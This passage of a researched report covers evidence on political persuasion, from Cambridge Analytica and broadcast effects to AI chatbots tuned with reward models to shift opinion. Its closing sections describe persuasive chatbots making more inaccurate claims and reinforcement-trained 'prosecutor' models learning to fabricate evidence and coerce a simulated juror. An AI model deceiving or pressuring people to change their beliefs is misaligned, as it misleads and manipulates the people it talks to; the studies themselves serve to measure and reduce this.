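Here the strength of the evidence means how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A perfectly rational person has α and β equal to 1. Someone with a β below 1 gives too little weight to new evidence.

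Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that free buses would cut traffic, then hears an argument of strength 2. A rational voter would move to 57%, but a voter with a β of 0.5 would move only half as far, to about 49%. If voters discount the argument this way because it comes from a politician, but fully accept one of strength 1.6 from a bus driver, the bus driver's argument works better, moving them to 52%. A simulation that treated everyone as rational would wrongly pick the politician's argument.

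This matters because Cheng and colleagues found that large models, left to themselves, come fairly close to the rational rule, and people often don't. The large models could follow other rules when told to, but small ones needed extra training. The tests used evidence from old London criminal trials and checked whether models obeyed the equations. They did not check which equation a real electorate obeys, and a campaign would need to know that. (The same paper used its simulated listeners to train persuaders, with gains of up to 12% over training on rational listeners alone.)

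The most encouraging evidence comes from comparisons with finished experiments. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and it did no worse on unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. But those experiments covered many subjects, and telling a strong treatment on one subject from a weak one on another is easier than ranking rival messages for the same cause. In very large studies that compared many treatments aimed at one outcome, the correlation was only about 0.4.

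Predicting individuals is harder still. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a simulated copy of each member of an American panel from that person's answers to hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their copies. The copies' answers were about 75% accurate, no better than those of simulated people given only demographics, which is how Simulmatics' 480 types could be described. The correlation between the copies' answers and the real ones was about 0.2, although the personal detail did improve this measure. The copies did worse on politics than on personality and social behaviour. They were also better at imitating people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views, so a campaign relying on them would understand poorer voters and committed partisans least well.

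Simulated people also tend to be too similar. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT rate political and social groups as particular Americans would. The average ratings came close to those in a real national survey, but the answers varied too little, which can badly distort a message test. In the earlier free-bus example, a shift of 0.10 scale points was 0.08 SD. If simulated respondents had half the normal spread, the same shift would look like 0.16 SD.

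Despite this, Aaru sells simulated respondents and has worked with political campaigns and the advertising group Interpublic, TechCrunch reported in December 2025. According to Semafor, Aaru accurately forecast a Democratic primary in New York in 2024. That result supports using it for polling, but forecasting a vote is a different skill from knowing which advertisement would change it.

### Nobody sees the drafts

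In 1940 reporters could find the government's interviewers because the interviewers went door to door. When a campaign tests advertisements on a paid panel, thousands of strangers see the drafts, and any of them could send one to a newspaper. A test on simulated respondents happens entirely on a computer, so an outsider would need a leak, an invoice, the company's own records, or a vendor who sought publicity, as Greenfield did, to learn about it. The public still has to see the winning message, but it doesn't see the rejected versions, which would show what the sender was aiming for.

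The persuader pays for this secrecy in accuracy. Whoever picks the highest score out of a hundred drafts will tend to pick one that the simulation has overrated. The formula given earlier for the best of *n* advertisements can be extended to show by how much. If *r* is the correlation between the simulation's predictions and the true effects, the winner's expected true effect is

0.8 + *r* × 0.3 × *m*(*n*),

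while the simulation will predict 0.8 + (0.3 / *r*) × *m*(*n*). This assumes that its errors are random and follow a bell curve. For a hundred drafts, with *m* at 2.51, the results in percentage points are as follows.

| Correlation with true effects | Effect the simulation predicts for its winner | Winner's expected true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.85 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
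| 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the campaign believes its chosen advertisement is worth 2.7 points, but it is actually worth 1.1. That is still better than an average draft, and the gain cost almost no money. But real errors are unlikely to be random. For example, if simulated voters are too impressed by statistics, the winner among a hundred drafts will be full of statistics, and choosing from a thousand will make the problem worse.

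A sensible campaign would test its finalist advertisements on real people. The earlier estimate was 2,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.10 scale points, so testing five finalists against a control group would take 15,600 respondents. Of these, 13,000 would see an advertisement before the public did.

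## Cambridge Analytica and the measured effects of mass media

Whereas Simulmatics sorted voters into 480 types, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, set out in 2014 to score them individually. It used the Facebook activity of some 30 million Americans to predict their personalities, so that campaigns could choose advertisements to suit them. Regulators later established that the company had obtained the data by deceiving people. Nobody has shown that its use of the data changed an election. Studies have measured the effects of television, radio and ordinary campaigning, which helps in judging how much effect Cambridge Analytica could have had.

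### One survey, 30 million profiles

Alexander Nix was chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, part of the British SCL group of companies. He and his colleagues had noticed research at the University of Cambridge that predicted people's personalities from the public pages they "liked" on Facebook. For instance, people who liked George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* tended to have conservative and conventional personalities.

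Commissioner Phillips wrote *Opinion of the Commission* in 2019 for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and never answered the charges, so the commission accepted its staff's account unopposed. The opinion describes four steps in the company's project to apply the idea.

1. In the summer of 2014, a survey firm recruited Americans to answer questions about themselves and their politics for a few dollars each.
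2. The survey asked them to connect a Facebook app, which copied their likes and those of their Facebook friends.
3. Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge researcher who owned the app, trained a model to predict people's survey answers from their likes. He then used it to score the friends, who had answered nothing.
4. Kogan's company matched the scores to American voter records and sent the results to SCL.

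Half of the respondents at first refused to connect the app. The company and Kogan then promised that the app would not download names "or any other identifiable information", but it still collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads to their profile. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people connected it. Each gave access to roughly 200 friends, so the app gathered data on another 50 to 65 million people, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. The project cost more than $500,000, or about two cents for each of those Americans.

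Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps a year to comply. Kogan already had an app, so he could still collect the friends' data.

### What the profiles were worth

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the company's computers and tried to reconstruct its methods. In a closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that SCL had mostly used free, standard software. SCL's staff tried many common types of model and kept whichever predicted best, as most data scientists would. They then grouped similar voters into possible audiences for advertisements.

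The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The survey respondents made up less than 1% of the people SCL had scored. The Cambridge researchers had claimed that their algorithm could judge someone's personality better than a spouse could. In the 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, the algorithm needed about 300 likes to do that, and ten likes were only enough to do better than a work colleague. Kogan generally treated ten as enough to be confident of a score.

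SCL claimed in its marketing to have "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. The largest files it found had 50 to 500 data points on each of 160 million people, and the personality data had about ten on each of 30 million. Some of the company's own staff doubted that the predictions were reliable and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

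The ICO suspected that SCL had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which data, if any, had gone into a particular part of a campaign. Even a complete record would not have shown whether the advertisements worked, because measuring their effect requires a control group.

The letter also reported that the company had taken no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, beyond some early work on membership data from the UK Independence Party. Several newspapers and politicians treated this as clearing the company. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter answered a committee's specific questions, and that informed critics had never made the allegation the letter was supposed to have disproved.

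### How it came out

Most of the people in the database had no way of noticing, because they had not taken the survey and a Facebook advertisement does not show why someone received it. Reporters first wrote about the company's use of Facebook data in December 2015. Facebook told the company to delete the data, and in April 2017 Nix signed a certificate saying the company had done so.

The story became a scandal in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former SCL employee, described the project to the *Observer* and the *New York Times*. Channel 4 News also broadcast undercover recordings of Nix. The ICO's investigators later found what appeared to be the same data stored in private Gmail accounts with little thought for security. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, gave journalists, researchers, campaigners and parliamentarians much of the credit for exposing a practice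 that few of the people affected had known about (*Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation*, 2020).

Regulators acted against Facebook and Nix without having to decide whether the advertisements had changed anyone's vote. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and £500,000 to the ICO over the misuse of their data. A British court fined SCL £18,000 for ignoring an order from the ICO. Britain's Insolvency Service disqualified Nix for seven years from running a company because he had caused or permitted SCL companies to market potentially unethical services, such as bribery and honey-trap stings.

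### The persuasion rate

Researchers have measured the effects of many other political messages, but the raw results are hard to compare. A leaflet that reaches every voter and a television channel that reaches one in ten might both raise a party's vote by one percentage point, and the channel would have had far more effect on each person it reached. Economists therefore use the persuasion rate: of the people who received a message and were not already convinced, the share who changed what they did. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the formula as

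persuasion rate = (*y*<sub>T</sub> − *y*<sub>C</sub>) / (*e*<sub>T</sub> − *e*<sub>C</sub>) × 1 / (1 − *y*<sub>0</sub>).

Here *y*<sub>T</sub> and *y*<sub>C</sub> are the shares of the treatment and control groups who did what the sender wanted, and *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>C</sub> are the shares who received the message. *y*<sub>0</sub> is the share who would have done it without any message.

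Suppose a campaign sends reminders to vote, and turnout rises by one percentage point. If only 10% of the group received a reminder and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. Although total turnout barely changed, the reminder worked on half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

### Fox News on cable

The best-known use of the formula is in DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007). Fox News, a conservative American channel, started in October 1996. Cable companies added it at different times, so one town might have it years before its neighbour. By November 2000, about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in the study had it on cable.

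The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox than in similar towns that did not. The towns that got Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed, so Fox probably had not just gone to places that were already becoming more conservative.

To get a persuasion rate, DellaVigna and Kaplan also had to estimate how many extra people watched. In their more cautious calculation, having Fox on cable raised the share of residents who saw any of it in a week by 12.7 points, and the Republican vote share by 0.42 points. A vote share leaves out people who stay at home, so they replaced the last term of the formula with turnout squared, divided by the share of adults who voted Democratic. That is 0.56² / 0.306, or 1.024, and the persuasion rate is

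0.0042 / 0.1271 × 1.024 = 0.034, or 3.4%.

In a town of 10,000 adults with these averages, Fox would gain 1,271 viewers, about 950 of whom did not already vote Republican. It would persuade 32 of them to vote Republican, 13 Democrats and 19 people who would otherwise not have voted. The Republican vote share would rise from 45.3% to 45.7%.

Comparing towns within the same county, rather than the same congressional district, raises the rate to 8.3%. The rate also depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. Counting only people who watched for a full half hour shrinks the audience by more than two-thirds and raises the rate to 11.6% for the district comparison and 28.3% for the county comparison, although the number of votes is the same. The same problem would arise with a chatbot, because someone has to decide whether one slanted answer makes a user part of the audience.

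The effect of Fox News was smaller in towns with more cable channels, in rural areas and in Republican districts, where fewer people were left to convince. It had not faded by 2004, even though viewers had had plenty of time to learn Fox's political leaning. Nationwide, it amounted to about 200,000 votes in 2000, when George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

### Rates for other messages

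DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated persuasion rates for many other studies, including these.

| Message | What people did | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstep canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 15.6% |
| One to three postcards, same election | Voted | 1.0% |
| Independent television station, Russia, 1999 | Voted for parties opposed to Putin | 7.7% |
| Newspaper endorsement of Al Gore that readers could have predicted, 2000 | Supported Gore | 2.0% |
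| Endorsement of Gore that surprised readers, 2000 | Supported Gore | 6.5% |
| Five extra clothing catalogues, frequent customers | Bought something | 6.9% |
| Five extra clothing catalogues, infrequent customers | Bought something | 4.2% |

The endorsements suggest that readers consider the source. Readers learned little about Gore from the *New York Times* endorsing a Democrat, and were influenced more by an endorsement from a Denver newspaper that might have backed his opponent.

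Evidence that consumer advertising works is weaker than the size of the industry suggests. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising between markets in the early 1960s, sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so it cut its spending. In an experiment by Yahoo! and a large retailer on more than 1.5 million people, the group assigned to see the advertisements bought 3% more, a difference that chance could explain. Small details can matter, though. A South African lender received applications from 9.1% of the customers whose letter included a photograph of a woman and 8.5% of those whose letter had no photograph. Cutting the interest rate from 6.5% to 4.5% had the same effect as adding the photograph.

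*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula for the persuasion rate often overstates the share of people whom a message caused to act. The rate is also a net figure, so if a broadcast wins over ten people and puts off four, the formula counts six. This can hide much of the broadcast's effect when an audience is divided.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government controlled radio news and slanted it against the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) compared places with better and worse access to radio, and found that radio reduced support for the Nazis before 1933. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations. The paper also found that by the election five weeks later, radio was winning votes for his party.

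Under the dictatorship, radio helped the Nazis recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. These effects were greatest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. Where anti-Semitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts reduced support for anti-Semitic policies, a difference that a national average would have concealed.

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged Hutu listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used this variation to estimate that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators. Much of the effect was indirect, as militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception. In an earlier version of the paper, he reported larger effects where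 Hutus were a large majority and where fewer people could read, and so had fewer other sources of information.

Radio also had effects in Rwanda that a survey of attitudes could have missed. In a year-long field experiment, Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had some communities listen to a soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed listeners' idea of what other people considered normal and some of their behaviour, but did little to change their personal beliefs.

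Fox, Nazi radio and RTLM reached people repeatedly, over weeks or years. Their effects were generally larger where the audience had fewer alternatives or already leaned towards the message, though Fox had fewer voters left to persuade in Republican districts. None of them hid its message, so these studies cannot show how much concealment would have added to the effects.

### Campaign contact and single advertisements

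In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, on campaign visits, calls, letters and advertising. Their best estimate was that these had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

Campaign contact did sometimes change people's minds long before election day, but the effect had usually gone by the time they voted. It could also work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who might care. Kalla and Broockman, writing in Good Authority, quoted Vox's summary of one of their main findings, that attempts to win swing voters seemed not to work at all, but added that the research was less discouraging for campaigns than it might look. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and referendums, where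 voters cannot simply follow their party. People's views of an unfamiliar policy or a new product may be similarly easy to change.

The evidence on television is thin. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, the 49 experiments included only one published test of candidates' television advertisements. An average of zero also can't rule out small effects that are worth paying for. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* put the effect of an advertisement in the less prominent races of 2020 at 0.015 percentage points in the field (15 people in every 100,000), compared with 1.51 in a survey. An experiment would need about 170 million people in each group, more than the number of Americans who voted that year, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the field effect.

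Survey experiments can detect more, partly for the reasons Hovland gave in 1959. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 of them during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 advertisements on about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on voting intentions was below one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

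Coppock and his colleagues tested whether these small averages concealed large effects that cancelled out, as had happened in Germany. They compared attacks with positive messages, early with late advertisements, and Democratic with Republican viewers, and found similarly small effects in each case. This weakens the commercial case for matching messages to each type of voter.

### What testing adds

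By the earlier calculation, the best of twelve advertisements in the 2020 presidential race would do about 60% better in a survey than an average one, but a campaign has to pay for the extra drafts and the respondents.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a typical US Senate race. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per respondent to test, and that a campaign that doesn't test its advertisements spends $200 on advertising for each vote it gains. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing advertisements.

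| Budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase | Cost per vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% | $124 |

Testing therefore helps rich campaigns most, because they can try more drafts and then show the winner to more people. The simulation assumes that an advertisement that does 50% better in a survey will also do 50% better on television. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption, but they found that policy advertisements that did well in one survey tended to do well again six months later.

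In the less prominent races, picking the best of twelve advertisements would raise the effect in the field from about 15 people per 100,000 to about 25. That difference might win a close race for a campaign that reached millions of voters, but the voters would have no chance of noticing it.

### What targeting adds

Cambridge Analytica's selling point was matching messages to people's personalities. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) tested this with language models and found a small advantage. It estimated that if 100,000 people saw a message that suited their personality, about 2,500 more would be persuaded than if the message had suited them less well.

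That figure is far larger than 15 in 100,000, but it measures how persuasive participants found a message. The researchers counted any rating above the middle of the scale as persuasion, and someone can find an advertisement persuasive because they already agree with it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) added pop-up warnings to messages of this kind. The matched messages kept an advantage, so a label may not protect people much. One possible reason is that knowing why you received a message doesn't give you a reason to doubt its content.

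Studies that measured changes of opinion have mostly found less benefit from targeting. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages tailored to participants' demographics and politics. Some people instead received a message written for someone with different characteristics, or the best message GPT-4 could write for a general audience. The messages changed opinions, but the correctly targeted ones did no better than the general one. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written messages also changed attitudes, by 2.5 to 4 points, and customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

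The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against concluding that targeting doesn't work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested one model with one way of instructing it, and thought better methods might show an advantage for targeting. Later experiments have tested the separate question of whether chatbots gain from personalising a whole conversation.

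The strongest result in favour of targeting comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin et al., 2023), which used no personality theory. The researchers tested a set of policy advertisements on a sample of Americans, used the results to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person, and then tested those predictions on new people. On average, targeted advertisements changed attitudes by at least 70% more than the alternatives, which included showing everyone the single advertisement that had tested best.

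Most of that advantage came from one of the two policies in the study. The advantage was also smaller when the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to talk to each person about. If the full 70% advantage carried over to a real campaign, the well-tested advertisement that moved 25 people in every 100,000 would move just over 40.

Tappin and colleagues found no added gain from matching on more than one characteristic. A campaign could therefore get the benefit by matching on age or party alone, which many American voter files already contain. On this evidence, Cambridge Analytica's clients had little to gain from data on Facebook likes.

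## Chatbots trained on measured opinion change

Campaigns choose among finished advertisements, whereas a chatbot can choose what to say each time it replies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a system that does this with university researchers and tried it on British adults. Hackenburg and colleagues published the results in *Science* in December 2025.

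Three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated three statements about one issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot, and rated the statements again. The chatbot was instructed to argue for a fixed position, except in the control group, where it chatted about something harmless, such as cats or working from home. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

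### How many people took part

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) and Vargiu and Nai's *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), both give the number of participants as nearly 77,000. The study's supplement lists 42,357 different people.

The three experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. That adds up to 76,977, but many people took part in more than one experiment, so the total counts some people more than once. There were more than 91,000 persuasive conversations because the first experiment included two per person.

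The double counting doesn't invalidate the comparisons, since the researchers assigned people at random each time, but the headline number overstates how much of the public the study covers. The researchers also debriefed everyone at the end of each experiment, so many people in the later ones probably guessed that the chatbot would try to change their minds. That could have made them more resistant or more obliging.

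### Conversation and the month after

In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about nine points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message by the same model. The American study *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

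A little over three of the nine points of opinion change from the conversation remained a month later. The researchers did this follow-up only in the first experiment, before they had built the system that selected replies, so nobody knows whether the extra persuasion from tuning lasts as long as the rest.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues built and used their reward model in four steps.

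1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, together with each participant's ratings before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off after its first turn, its second turn and so on, to get many partial conversations.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also learned to predict other things, such as the person's next message, which helped to stop it from memorising the examples.
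4. In the later experiments, the reward model scored 12 drafts by the chatbot at every turn (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the winner.

The chatbot did not change and wrote the same kinds of reply as before, but the reward model selected which ones people saw. Someone reading the chatbot's instructions would have found no sign of this selection.

The earlier formula for choosing advertisements with simulated voters also gives the gain from choosing replies:

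expected gain = *r* × *s* × *m*(*k*)

As before, *r* is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and *m* is about 1.63 for the best of 12 candidates and about 1.87 for the best of 20. The standard deviation of the replies' true effects, *s*, replaces the 0.3 points used for advertisements.

The study doesn't report how accurate the reward model was, so the values of *r* and *s* in this example are invented. Suppose *r* is 0.2, meaning the model predicts fairly poorly, and *s* is 1, meaning replies differ by about one point in their effect on the person's final rating. Choosing the draft the model scores highest out of 12 gains 0.2 × 1 × 1.63, or 0.33 points per reply. If these gains add up over seven replies, the total is 2.3 points. The second column repeats the calculation for a model whose drafts are more alike.

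| | Varied drafts | Similar drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per turn | 12 | 20 |
| Correlation with true effects (invented) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spread of true effects, in points (invented) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Gain per reply | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Gain over seven replies | 2.3 | 0.8 |

These totals are close to what the researchers measured because the inputs were chosen to produce that match. Two open Llama models moved opinion by 7.3 points without the reward model, which added another 2.32 points. In the second experiment, the reward model had no measurable effect on the persuasiveness of OpenAI's models (−0.08 points), though the estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with a gain of up to about 0.8 points. In the third, it added only 0.80 points to the effect of models from OpenAI and xAI.

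Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their developers had already trained them to respond consistently. If all twelve drafts make the same argument, there is little to choose from. The reward model may also have been worse at scoring these models' replies, because it was trained on data from the first experiment, which included none of the newer commercial models. A spread of 1 and an accuracy of 0.06 would give the same 0.8 points, so the size of the gain can't distinguish between these explanations.

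The formula also implies that going from 12 drafts to 20 raises the gain by only 15%, whereas doubling the accuracy of the predictions doubles it. But better predictions probably require more conversations with real people, which are the main expense. Letting the system choose between strategies might be a cheaper improvement. In the experiments, all the candidate replies in a conversation followed one fixed strategy, such as telling stories, so the researchers regard their gains as a lower bound.

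With the reward model, the smaller Llama became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, and the researchers warn that people with few resources could build persuasive systems and escape the large companies' safeguards. They demonstrated this only partly, because their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. An imitator would need the data and either OpenAI's cooperation or a substitute that the researchers did not test.

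### Copying successful conversations

The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had moved people more than their starting opinions and backgrounds would predict. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. A conversation can succeed because the participant happened to be persuadable, in which case imitating the chatbot's messages doesn't make a model more persuasive.

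*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a study of 835 Americans who read texts on ten issues. Training a small model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 SD. A further stage taught it which of two arguments had produced more measured opinion change, and added only 0.03 SD.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The model in the American study had already been trained on conspiracy texts, so it may have had more room to improve. With about 167 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 SD or more, so it could have missed a real benefit from the last stage. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in the same experiment, which also suggests that it was not very sensitive.

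### What changed opinions most

Selection by a reward model was one of several ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. The table gives the average gain from each in the *Science* study, in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, Llama models | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
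| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, commercial models (both experiments) | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The largest gain in persuasiveness came from an ordinary product update to GPT-4o. The two versions were thought to be the same size but differed in their post-training, and OpenAI does not disclose enough about that training for outsiders to say what made the difference. The update increased persuasiveness more than the researchers' deliberate attempt to tune the same company's models did. A chatbot can evidently become more persuasive without anyone outside the company knowing, and perhaps without anyone inside it intending the change.

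Model size mattered less. The 1.59 points come from a line fitted through 17 models, and among commercial models alone the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger than GPT-4o, were less persuasive than its March version. Far more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date, but the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o still shows how much post-training can affect persuasiveness.

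Personalisation had little effect, as in most earlier research on targeting. The researchers tried putting a person's initial opinion and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, training on personal data, and giving the reward model details such as age, education and party. None of these methods added more than one point. A chatbot already adapts to what people say in the conversation, so having information about them beforehand may add little.

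Two of the eight strategies tested, both well known, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. They were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. This is evidence about how these models carried out the strategies, and a human canvasser might do better.

### More facts and less accuracy

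The facts-and-evidence strategy worked best, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this points to the main mechanism. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all the chatbot versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

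The evidence for this is good but weaker than the percentages suggest. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers randomised the strategy rather than the number of claims, and instructions to use evidence probably change a chatbot's tone and structure too. The number of claims also can't explain the reward model's full effect. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. It must also have selected for something else, perhaps claims that answered the person's particular objection.

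The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' scores.

The chatbots were less accurate in the conditions where they were more persuasive. When instructed to use evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. People in the evidence group therefore saw roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. The March version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August version. The reward model also lowered accuracy, but only by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama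 models.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if someone used every method at once. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, instructions, tuning and personalisation was predicted to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who were initially opposed, they moved it by 26.1 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

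### Did the false claims persuade anyone?

The study offers several pieces of evidence that when a persuasive chatbot says more false things, the falsehoods are not what persuades people.

The most direct test of whether fabrication makes a chatbot more persuasive is an experiment with the larger Llama. Some participants talked to a version told to use evidence, and others to a version also told to make evidence up. The second version was 2.5 percentage points less accurate. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. The test is weak, however, because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed how much the model fabricated.

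A second analysis compared all the conditions in each experiment, using the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate claims to predict how far opinions moved. One more inaccurate claim raises both counts, so the predicted difference it makes is the sum of the two estimates.

| Conversations | One more accurate claim | One more inaccurate claim |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | +1.21 | −2.24 |
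| First experiment, second conversation | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| Second experiment | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Third experiment | +0.31 | +0.01 |

In the third experiment, which used only commercial models, an inaccurate claim added almost nothing. The large negative figure in the first row probably comes from including some very small models, which got facts wrong and were also less persuasive for other reasons, rather than from an effect of falsehood. The estimate in the second row is too imprecise to support any conclusion.

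Training on successful conversations provides a further clue. It made the Llama models more accurate, by 4.9 percentage points, without making them less persuasive.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material, which would make the falsehoods a by-product of volume. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by randomly giving people a true or false version of the same argument. The study also reports averages, so it can't rule out that a particular well-chosen lie would work very well.

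Anyone setting rules needs to know whether a chatbot's false claims help it persuade or are only a by-product. If they add nothing, a company could remove them with little loss of persuasion and would have no excuse for leaving them in. The person who came away believing seven false things has been misled in either case.

### Rewarding a simulated juror's change of mind

When a reward model is used to choose among twelve drafts, the chosen reply is always one the chatbot might have written anyway. If a particular falsehood appears in one of every thousand drafts, selection can raise its rate to at most 12 in a thousand replies. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards replies that scored well, which can make a rare kind of reply the usual one.

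Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small Qwen models on measured opinion change. Each model played the prosecutor in cases from real trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and a larger Qwen model played a juror. The prosecutor had a list of evidence and three turns to speak, and after each turn the juror gave the probability that it would convict. Some jurors started at 50%, and "stubborn" ones started at 10%.

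The reward was

final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score only checked that the model had laid out its answer correctly. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the prosecutor told the truth. The advantage of the courtroom is that anyone can compare the prosecutor's claims with the list of evidence, which is impossible in an open political argument.

Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average, and the larger one by 0.37. After 100 rounds of training, both raised it by 0.86, so a juror who began at 10% ended at about 96%.

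The models had also become much less honest. Wei and colleagues used a list of 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 as misaligned because they distort the facts or coerce the listener. The average number of misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than a quarter. With stubborn jurors, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Coercion also increased, mostly through statements telling the juror what to believe, such as "I urge you to update your belief". The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

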